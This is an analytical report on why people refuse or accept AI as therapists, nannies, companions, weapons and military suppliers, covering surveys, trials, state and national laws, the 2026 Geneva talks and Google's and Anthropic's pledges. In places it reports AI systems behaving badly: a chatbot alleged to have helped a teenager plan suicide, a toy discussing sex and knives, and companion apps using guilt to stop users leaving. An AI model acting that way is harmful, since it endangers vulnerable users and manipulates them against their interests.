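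Supervising a machine therapist can take much less of a clinician's time than giving therapy. If a clinician takes 20 seconds to read each message and its reply, 260 exchanges over eight weeks take about 87 minutes. Weekly hour-long sessions over the same period would take eight hours, so one clinician could look after five or six times as many people. But a supervisor who reads 2,000 acceptable replies for every bad one may not be paying attention when the bad one comes, a problem already familiar in radiology and lending.

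On balance, there is a strong case for barring machines from posing as therapists, but a weak one for forbidding clinicians to offer a tested, supervised program. The Illinois regulator publicly justified the state's ban on grounds of performance. OPEN MINDS's *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* quotes the regulator's secretary, Mario Treto, objecting to "computer programs that pull information from all corners of the internet". But the Act makes no exception for programs that perform well, so a successful trial would not lift the ban unless legislators amended it.

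As of December 2026, the refusal in therapy holds for licensed professionals and for products sold as therapy in the states with strict bans. It has little effect on the much larger number of people who use ordinary chatbots. The demand for machine therapy seems to have moved to these chatbots, but this is unproven, because people were already confiding in them before the bans and nobody has shown that Illinois residents did so more afterwards.

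### Children

Parents have not been similarly tempted to replace childcare workers. Childcare is expensive because one adult can safely look after only a few small children, but no machine can yet be left in charge of a toddler. The refusal to use robot nannies holds, but for now parents give up nothing by refusing. The high repugnance score is therefore a poor guide to what they would do if a safe robot cost a tenth as much as a nursery.

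Older children can already talk to machines when no adult is there to refuse on their behalf. Ryan McBain and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2025 that 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21, had used generative AI for advice when sad, angry or nervous. More than nine in ten users said the advice had helped, although a reply may comfort a teenager without being good for them. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death.

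Lawmakers have mostly responded by making such chatbots safer for children instead of forbidding them. Nevada's law is stricter in one respect, as it bars schools from using AI as a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. The ban has a real downside because schools are short of counsellors. Friis and Riley class school psychologists among the occupations in which AI is becoming capable but people still reject it, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. In 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have tightly restricted minors' access to companion chatbots, saying it could amount to a ban on most chatbot use by young people, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. In September 2026 he signed a milder law that requires independent child safety audits and lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent, sue the operator,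 according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

Toys have followed a similar course. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG found that Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, would discuss sexual practices and say where to find knives. The manufacturer, FoloToy, withdrew the bear, then put it back on sale within weeks after what it described as a safety review. Sales stopped because of what the bear said, and once the company claimed to have fixed that, the objection to a machine keeping a small child company did not keep it off the market.

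## Intimacy: companion chatbots and sex robots

An adult who wants a machine as a friend or lover doesn't need approval from a court, employer or licensing board. As with therapy, people who say they reject AI companions may also use them, so what people say about these products is a poor guide to what they do.

### What people say about AI partners

Americans consider romance with a machine one of the least acceptable uses of AI. On Eriksson and colleagues' seven-point scale, a sexual relationship with an AI robot scored 1.99, and a romance with an AI that only speaks or writes scored 2.11. Fear of harm explains only a little of this objection. Of the respondents who judged the second case, 46% called it risky and 91% called it unnatural. By the equation for personal uses, an AI partner that nobody thought risky would score about half a point higher, still well below the neutral score of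 4.

Other surveys measure what people want for themselves. Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026) reports that 92% of 1,000 adults said they were unlikely to consider an AI partner. Not wanting an AI partner is weaker than repugnance, which would include objecting to other people having one.

Young people are more hopeful about AI romance. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 10,000 people in six large economies. Almost half of the young adults thought AI romance would make people happier over the next decade, compared with a quarter of those aged 55 and over. But young people can also be stricter about it. In a July poll of 2,000 Americans (Talker Research, 2026), 24% said that flirting with AI counts as cheating. Younger respondents were more likely to think so, perhaps because people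 who can imagine loving a chatbot can more easily imagine a partner cheating with one.

### How many people use them

Estimates of use range from 4% to 27% of American adults, mostly because researchers count different things. Pew Research Center (2026) reported the lowest figure, from a February 2026 survey that asked 5,119 adults whether they ever used chatbots for various purposes.

| Ever use chatbots for | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
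|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% | 10% |
| Companionship | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% | 4% |

The highest estimate comes from a May 2026 survey by Elon University. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center, counts anyone who uses AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, including amusement and relationship advice. By that definition, 27% of adults who use the internet are "AI companion users", as are almost 40% of those under 50, according to Newsday.

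Many people who have tried a chatbot for company do not make a habit of it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that began with a survey of British adults. A third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly. Participants mostly used general assistants such as ChatGPT instead of products designed for companionship.

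*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which roughly three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half did so at least a few times a month. In a Pew survey, much smaller shares of teenagers reported using AI for casual conversation (16%) or emotional support (12%), according to *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026). A teenager who jokes with a fictional character may count as a companion user only in the first survey.

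Figures for romance are the least reliable. In the Elon survey, 9% of companion users, or about 2.4% of adults online, had ever tried sexual chat or roleplay. A Gallup survey described in Leodex's *Study* found that about one in ten Americans aged 18 to 28 used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend at least monthly. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that only 7% of adults under 30 ever use chatbots for companionship, unless many people who use them for romance don't call it companionship.

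Sex robots, which are usually dolls with a moving, talking head, remain very rare. Respondents in Eriksson and colleagues' study rated their experience of sex with one at an average of 1.09 on a scale that starts at 1. The robots cost thousands of dollars and do little, so most people lose nothing by refusing them.

### Price, availability and attachment

Companion apps are cheap, and most users evidently pay nothing. According to Legis1, people had downloaded the apps 220 million times by July 2025, and one industry analysis projected revenue of $120 million for that year, or about 55 cents per download. Unlike friends, the apps are always available and expect nothing in return. One of Elon's respondents described AI as "an entity with no schedule conflicts". *AI Chatbots as Companions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists unlimited availability, validation and freedom from judgement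 among the attractions.

Some makers also design their products to keep people talking. Julian De Freitas and colleagues audited six major companion apps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that five of them responded to a user's goodbye with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something, and that these tactics increased engagement. A company that doesn't use such tactics loses its users' time to rivals, much as Shleifer's scrupulous firm loses its profits.

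General assistants may become more companionable without anyone planning it. Developers train models partly on users' ratings of short conversations, and people at first prefer warm chatbots. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they increasingly behaved as if they wanted a relationship with the user.

### Effects on loneliness and dependence

Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while, as De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments lasting up to a week. Longer trials have been less encouraging.

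In Kirk and colleagues' main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal workings to produce five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and showed an interest in the user. Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people who had the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were more inclined to seek AI companionship. They were no less lonely, depressed or anxious than people who had the cold versions.

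Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as an early sign that dependence may be forming. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, but that figure includes people given cold versions, so comparing the versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. When the warm version also discussed personal problems, it was one more for every 11. The trial may understate the danger to lonely people who choose a companion and talk to it for hours, because its participants came from the general population and were assigned short sessions.

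A smaller trial, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. With so few participants, the trial could have missed small benefits or harms.

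Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 ChatGPT users for four weeks in a 2025 trial conducted with OpenAI. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed heavily engaged with chatbots reported lower well-being and spent less time with others in person, though these problems may also have led to the heavy use.

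Taking AI away gives better evidence about established users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the ban ended. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked a chatbot.

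The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the other group dropped out, which could have distorted the comparison. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence about people in love with a chatbot. But it suggests that using AI can reduce people's human company even when they aren't looking for a substitute for it.

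### Campaigns and laws

In 2015, when few sex robots existed, Kathleen Richardson, a British anthropologist, and Erik Billing, a Swedish computer scientist, launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots. They argued that the machines copy the relationship between a prostitute and a buyer, in which only the buyer's wishes count, and would encourage men to treat women and children as objects. Improving the robots would not remove this objection and might strengthen it. The campaign attracted wide publicity but has not won a national ban on sex robots for adults.

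In 2018 a Canadian company planned to open a showroom in Houston where customers could pay to try its sex dolls. The city council then banned sex with such devices on business premises, but customers could still buy one and take it home. In 2019 Florida went further for childlike sex dolls and made it illegal to own one.

California's 2025 companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, lets adults use any companion they like but sets rules for operators. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, they must give a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to block sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

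Other states have copied much of this. Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). New York's legislature voted in June to bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

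The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors in the United States and require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. It could then go to the full Senate, but the House has passed its own package of online safety bills, which several senators call "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

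China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. The draft barred companies from aiming to replace human contact or cause addiction when designing their products, and required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. A person would have to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. The final version took effect in July 2026 and bars companies from offering minors a virtual partner or relative. China therefore interferes more than California in how adults use companions, but both allow adults to have them.

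### Why adults are left alone

Restricting children's use is politically easy. Most people accept that children cannot judge what is good for them, and adults lose little from a ban that does not apply to them. The victims are also visible. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the Senate committee vote. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators react by reflex to every new technology. Ambrose works for a think tank that receives money from technology companies, but the pattern is familiar from social media and video games.

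A ban for adults would be much harder to write. Most people who seek company from AI use a general assistant, so the law would have to regulate what they say to it. In the United States, such a law would also restrict speech. EFF, a digital rights group, already objects that the GUARD Act's definitions could cover customer service bots and search summaries, and that checking users' ages threatens their privacy. A ban for adults would face the same objections and have less public sympathy.

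Free speech cannot be the whole explanation, since China's government has far more power to restrict speech and still permits adult use. Enforcement is a problem in any country because satisfied users seldom complain. Companies also have money at stake. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws — while pushing for loopholes* (McQue, 2026) describes their efforts to shape state laws to exempt some of their main products.

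Disclosure and suicide procedures are easier for companies to accept because they leave the product on sale. Disclosure probably changes little for adults, most of whom know they are talking to a machine. One of Elon's respondents, isolated by poor health, wrote that AI has no real feelings and "is just telling me what I want to hear", yet relied on it for company. Suicide procedures may save lives, but they don't address the belief that the relationship itself is wrong. Almost no law covering adults reflects that belief.

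### Loneliness or approval

All this use does not show that people approve of AI companions, because many users may simply be lonely. Another of Elon's respondents had no friends, but imagined they would rather chat with friends if they had any. In the same survey, by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 59% of companion users would rather talk to friends or family than to AI, 27% valued the two equally, and 11% preferred AI.

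People also turn to AI companions for reasons other than loneliness. Kirk and colleagues found that heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely as others to have sought emotional support or company from it, which suggests that familiarity matters too. More than 17% of married young adults regularly interact with AI companions, according to Leodex. Some may be lonely in their marriages, but others are probably curious or bored.

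Whether people hide their use of AI companions is better evidence of social approval than whether they use them. Leodex's headline finding is that half of young adults hide their use of AI romantic companions from their partners. People have less reason to hide something nobody would criticise, so people probably still object to AI romance, even in the generation most likely to try it. The objection may be weaker for friendship, since 31% of the companion users in Elon's sample call their chatbot a friend.

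If loneliness drives the demand, it pushes individuals to abandon their refusal much as competition pushes firms. A lonely person who refuses a chatbot is left with empty evenings. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that other people's choices could leave that person with even less company. When someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning her brother, he also loses a conversation, whether or not he uses AI himself.

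## War: weapons that choose their own targets

An army that refuses a weapon its enemy has may lose soldiers or territory, which is a greater risk than the loneliness a person may face after refusing a chatbot. No higher authority can force both sides to give the weapon up.

### From detection to strike

American forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a drone is searching for artillery. It finds a shape that might be a gun, fixes it by establishing what and where it is, and tracks it in case it moves. Targeting means deciding whether to attack and with what. This includes judging whether the object is a lawful target and whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive. Engaging means firing, and assessing means checking the damage.

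Software can help with all six steps, but an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person "in the loop" approves each attack. A person "on the loop" watches and can stop an attack the machine has begun. A person "out of the loop" sets limits in advance, such as the type of target and the area, and then takes no further part. Israel's Harpy drone works in this last way. The people who launch it choose enemy radars as the type of target, but not which radar it attacks. According to Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), the drone searches for radar signals after launch and dives at the source, and the people who launched it can no longer override it.

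Human supervision achieves little if the supervisor can only trust what the machine reports. Critics of autonomous weapons therefore ask for "meaningful human control", a term governments have never agreed on how to define. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes it as requiring a person who can make sense of the system's behaviour, follow it as it happens, intervene if it errs, and be held responsible for the result. Even trained crews can lack the first three abilities. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and an American one after mistaking them for missiles, although a crew was supervising each battery.

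### Error, responsibility and dignity

Machines may be bad at telling fighters from civilians, especially where fighters deliberately live and dress like everyone else. A program may not recognise, as a soldier might, that men firing rifles at a wedding are celebrating, and a flawed program can repeat its mistake in every strike until somebody notices. Defenders of the weapons reply that this depends on the state of the technology. They add that a machine need not shoot first to save itself, can draw on more sensors than a soldier, and feels no fear or desire for revenge. The reply is convincing for attacks on warships, which look distinctive and usually have few civilians nearby, but weaker for attacks in towns. An enemy who learns how the software recognises targets will also try to fool it, so software that did well in tests may later do worse.

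The argument from responsibility is that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon killed civilians. The commander may have been unable to foresee or control what it did, and punishing a machine is pointless. Marcus Schulzke, cited by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, replies that armies already share responsibility up the chain of command, so commanders and programmers would have to answer for any failure to take precautions. That covers carelessness, but it leaves nobody to blame when everyone took proper care and the weapon still went wrong. The same is already true when a careful human pilot makes an honest mistake.

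Those who argue from dignity object to how the victim dies, even if the machine makes no mistake. They say a soldier can look at an enemy and decide not to shoot, while a machine doesn't understand what taking a life means and treats the person as a data point. Critics reply that this difference may not matter to the victim, and that human soldiers often fall far short of weighing each life. An artillery crew that shells a map reference doesn't consider its victims as individuals either. The dignity argument is hardest to defend when a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, because anyone who still rejects the machine must accept extra deaths.

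The argument from error is performance-based and the argument from dignity is principle-based. The argument from responsibility is performance-based if people want someone who can be punished and made to pay compensation, and principle-based if they think a human must bear the moral weight of killing.

### What the public objects to

Simple polls find widespread opposition to autonomous weapons. Ipsos, in *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reported that 22% supported using them in war. In India, supporters outnumbered opponents by 50% to 37%, and Israelis were evenly divided. The poll dates from 2018, according to Human Rights Watch (2019), which campaigns for a ban. Ipsos asked about the weapons without describing any situation or alternative, so some respondents may have been expressing their dislike of war.

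Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Respondents in every country rated this last use least appropriate, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Describing the system as defensive probably raised its ratings, because people may accept a machine that defends their own troops and still reject one that hunts for people to attack.

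The survey also measured principled opposition, such as the belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. This opposition had almost no connection with people's views of military AI as a whole. It predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system, but believing that AI benefits society predicted higher support about four times as strongly. Oddly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more willing to accept its military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may fear that rival countries will develop it anyway. If so, warnings about AI's power could weaken the refusal, though the survey cannot rule out other explanations.

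Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested whether better performance makes people more willing to accept autonomous weapons. In 2022 they told 999 Americans about a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria, in which the commander could attack a training camp with either a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. Among people given no information about errors, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. The reported odds imply that about 13% preferred it among those told that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. Among those told that the remote-controlled drone was modestly more likely to make that mistake, about 60% chose the autonomous one.

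This large shift suggests that much of the initial aversion came from assuming that the autonomous drone was less accurate. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, people guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target 55% of the time and the remote-controlled one 37%. Yet making the remote-controlled drone much more dangerous did not reliably increase support for the autonomous one further. About a third still wanted the human pilot. These people, like the similar share of Bigman and Gray's participants who kept the less reliable doctor, are the most likely to object on principle.

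The other two arguments, accountability and dignity, seem to matter less to the public than to philosophers. Telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no difference to their choice. In another survey, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. 71% saw no difference in dignity between the autonomous drone and the human-piloted one. People who cared more about dignity in general tended to prefer the human pilot, but this tendency was much weaker when the human pilot posed the greater danger to civilians.

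*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, extended the research to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises the results. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

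These experiments weaken the claim that the public rejects autonomous weapons purely on principle, but they don't show that people would welcome such weapons in a real war. Participants had to choose between two ways of carrying out a strike, and were given precise error rates by a source they had no reason to distrust. In wartime the figures would come from an army that wanted to use the weapon. A single televised massacre could also affect public opinion more than years of low error rates.

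### Jamming, speed and numbers

In Ukraine, jamming is the main pressure towards autonomy. The pilot of a small attack drone sees through its camera and steers it by radio. An enemy jammer drowns out the signal, often in the last seconds of the flight, when the drone flies low and its link is weakest. Both sides have therefore fitted drones with software for the final approach. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and the software tracks it and flies the drone the rest of the way.

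Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about 670 drones to hit 100 vehicles without the software and about 130 with it. Few armies could give up that advantage while their enemy kept it.

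But a human still picks the target in these attacks, so armies can get most of this gain without autonomous weapons. Both sides also use drones that trail a thin optical cable, which radio jammers can't affect. The cable limits how far and how freely the drone can fly, but the pilot keeps control until impact. Jamming therefore makes radio control harder without forcing armies to let machines choose whom to kill.

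The refusal puts a military at a greater disadvantage when a drone must search for targets without a link to its operator, or when attacks come too fast for a person to judge. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that appears on radar 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. If ten arrive together, a single operator has five seconds for each. For this reason, navies have for decades had guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. The refusal also requires more people, because flying a hundred remote-controlled drones at once takes about a hundred pilots, while one person could launch a hundred autonomous ones.

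AI-assisted weapons have already appeared in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Weapons that choose their own human targets still seem rare. Activists say armed drones have attacked independently in a few cases, but there has been no widespread rollout, as ABC News reports in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Outsiders can seldom check such claims, because they may not be able to tell from a wrecked drone whether a pilot or a program chose its target.

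Machines can also do much of the work of choosing targets when the weapons themselves are not autonomous. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources in Israeli intelligence said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. At that pace, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days, and at that error rate about 3,700 of them would be mistakes. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine each target independently.

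If the magazine's account is right, humans had only nominal control over many strikes in Gaza, even though human pilots dropped the bombs. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered those strikes. Jungherr and colleagues note reports that AI also helped select targets for American air strikes on Iran in 2026, and that it let the United States hit an unprecedented number of them in a short time. A military that can find targets that fast must either use many more reviewers or spend much less time on each target.

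### What American policy requires

American policy doesn't require a human to approve each attack. The Pentagon's main rule on the subject, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Its 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. For a gun that defends a ship against missiles, judgment may consist of deciding when to switch it on.

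The directive does require senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and developers to test them in realistic conditions. But some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Such needs are most likely in a war against a capable enemy, when the pressure to abandon the refusal is also strongest. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) identifies another weakness, the lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

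Meanwhile the American government is pressing ahead. In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the country's twelfth combatant command. That would put it on a level with the commands that run American operations in Europe or in space. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command could operate entirely under the existing directive, but it would give senior officers budgets and careers that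 depend on autonomous warfare, and so a reason to resist tighter limits. Some of the pressure for limits now comes from AI firms that restrict military use of their models.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution supporting further talks on autonomous weapons, but the Assembly's resolutions are not binding.

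Supporters of a treaty saw the convention's Review Conference, held from 16 to 21 November 2026, as the moment to begin formal negotiations. In October, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, had called for 25 days of negotiation during 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which relays *Guardian* reporting. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

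The Straits Times reports that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed such rules. The United States largely preferred to let each state set its own controls in line with the existing laws of war. Many of the treaty's supporters have no serious programme to give up, so their votes are weak evidence that they would keep refusing under pressure. The support of France, Germany and Italy is stronger evidence because they have large arms industries.

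Russia held up the opening day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The negotiators then spent the week weakening the text to find a version everyone would accept. Løvold (2026) traces the changes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Stage | What states would agree to do |
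|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to spell out existing law |
| Around midnight | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus |

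Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but ABC News also reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. According to Løvold, Russia reportedly refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed states to the goal of new law. Under the adopted wording, Russia or the United States can still block binding rules when the work is finished.

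The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that others might view it less favorably. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a binding agreement. Three days later, the ICRC's president argued before the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control.

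The majority could have left the convention and written its own treaty, as states had done for some earlier weapons bans. A separate treaty would have been quicker but would have bound only the states that joined. Staying kept the main producers of the weapons in the talks but gave each of them a veto. Staying makes sense if Russia and the United States might change their minds by 2028. Otherwise, it gives them two more years to build and deploy the weapons, which armies will find harder to give up once their plans depend on them.

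### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China have come closer to agreement on nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. The White House recorded this in its account of the meeting, but the two presidents signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. The United States had already made a similar promise on its own in the nuclear policy it published in 2022.

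The latest statement on military decisions in general is weaker still. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Being "involved" could mean spending as little as 20 seconds on each target. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's account did call for keeping AI "always under human control", a broader phrase that doesn't mention weapons or specify what counts as control.

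The promise not to let AI decide on a nuclear launch is easier to keep. Americans in Eriksson and colleagues' survey found letting AI make that decision almost wholly unacceptable, so a leader who proposed it would face intense opposition. It would also bring little military benefit, because a president has minutes to respond to a warning, and a country with missile submarines can retaliate even if its leaders wait to see whether the warning is real. Waiting can be vital because warnings can be wrong. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of five American missiles was false.

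Still, automation can help a government deter an attack. An enemy may doubt that a leader would order a nuclear strike, but has less reason to doubt that a machine would launch one if nobody could call it off. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

Neither Washington nor Beijing could easily tell whether the other was keeping its word. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would have to examine secret software and procedures to learn whether an officer still makes the decision to launch. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same problem, because a single drone can wait for a pilot's order or choose its own target, depending on its software, and an army could switch between the two overnight.

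## AI companies that set limits for themselves

Armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies, and a company can refuse to sell them systems that no treaty forbids. The refusal has little effect on the customer if a rival will sell the same thing. Some developers have also promised to hold back their most powerful models until they can make them safe, and rivals can take advantage of the delay.

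### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon to analyse drone footage with AI, in a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of Google employees revolted against the work, according to Bergen, in *Google pledges not to use AI for weapons, surveillance*. Google confirmed in 2018 that it would not renew the contract. Days later it promised not to use AI for weapons, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reports. The promise, quoted in *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*, also covered any other technology designed or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

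Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons was narrower than it sounded. Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). The pledge might even have allowed Maven, since software that labels vehicles in drone footage is arguably not a weapon. Peter Asaro, an academic who had campaigned against Google's military work, called the weapons pledge "really strong" in Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*. He was less impressed by Google's promise to avoid surveillance that violates international norms, because norms differ so much around the world.

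The pledge cost Google little at first. In 2018 The Intercept published internal emails in which the company expected its Maven work to grow from $15 million to $250 million a year. Even the larger sum was less than 0.2% of its parent company's revenue that year. Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said the work might conflict with its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so it might have lost anyway.

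Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of Maven. In 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of the project, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Refusing the work now meant giving up more money, and the employees who had forced Google to refuse it had lost influence. In April 2024 Google dismissed dozens of workers after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

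In February 2025 Google deleted its list of forbidden AI applications. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Five months later Google signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the American armed forces. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed similar contracts, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The planned uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting".

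### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began supplying American defence and intelligence agencies in 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The company had different reasons for each limit. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's models are too unreliable to control them, but he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence and offered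 to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. The best-known corporate refusal to arm autonomous weapons is therefore mainly an objection to how well the models perform.

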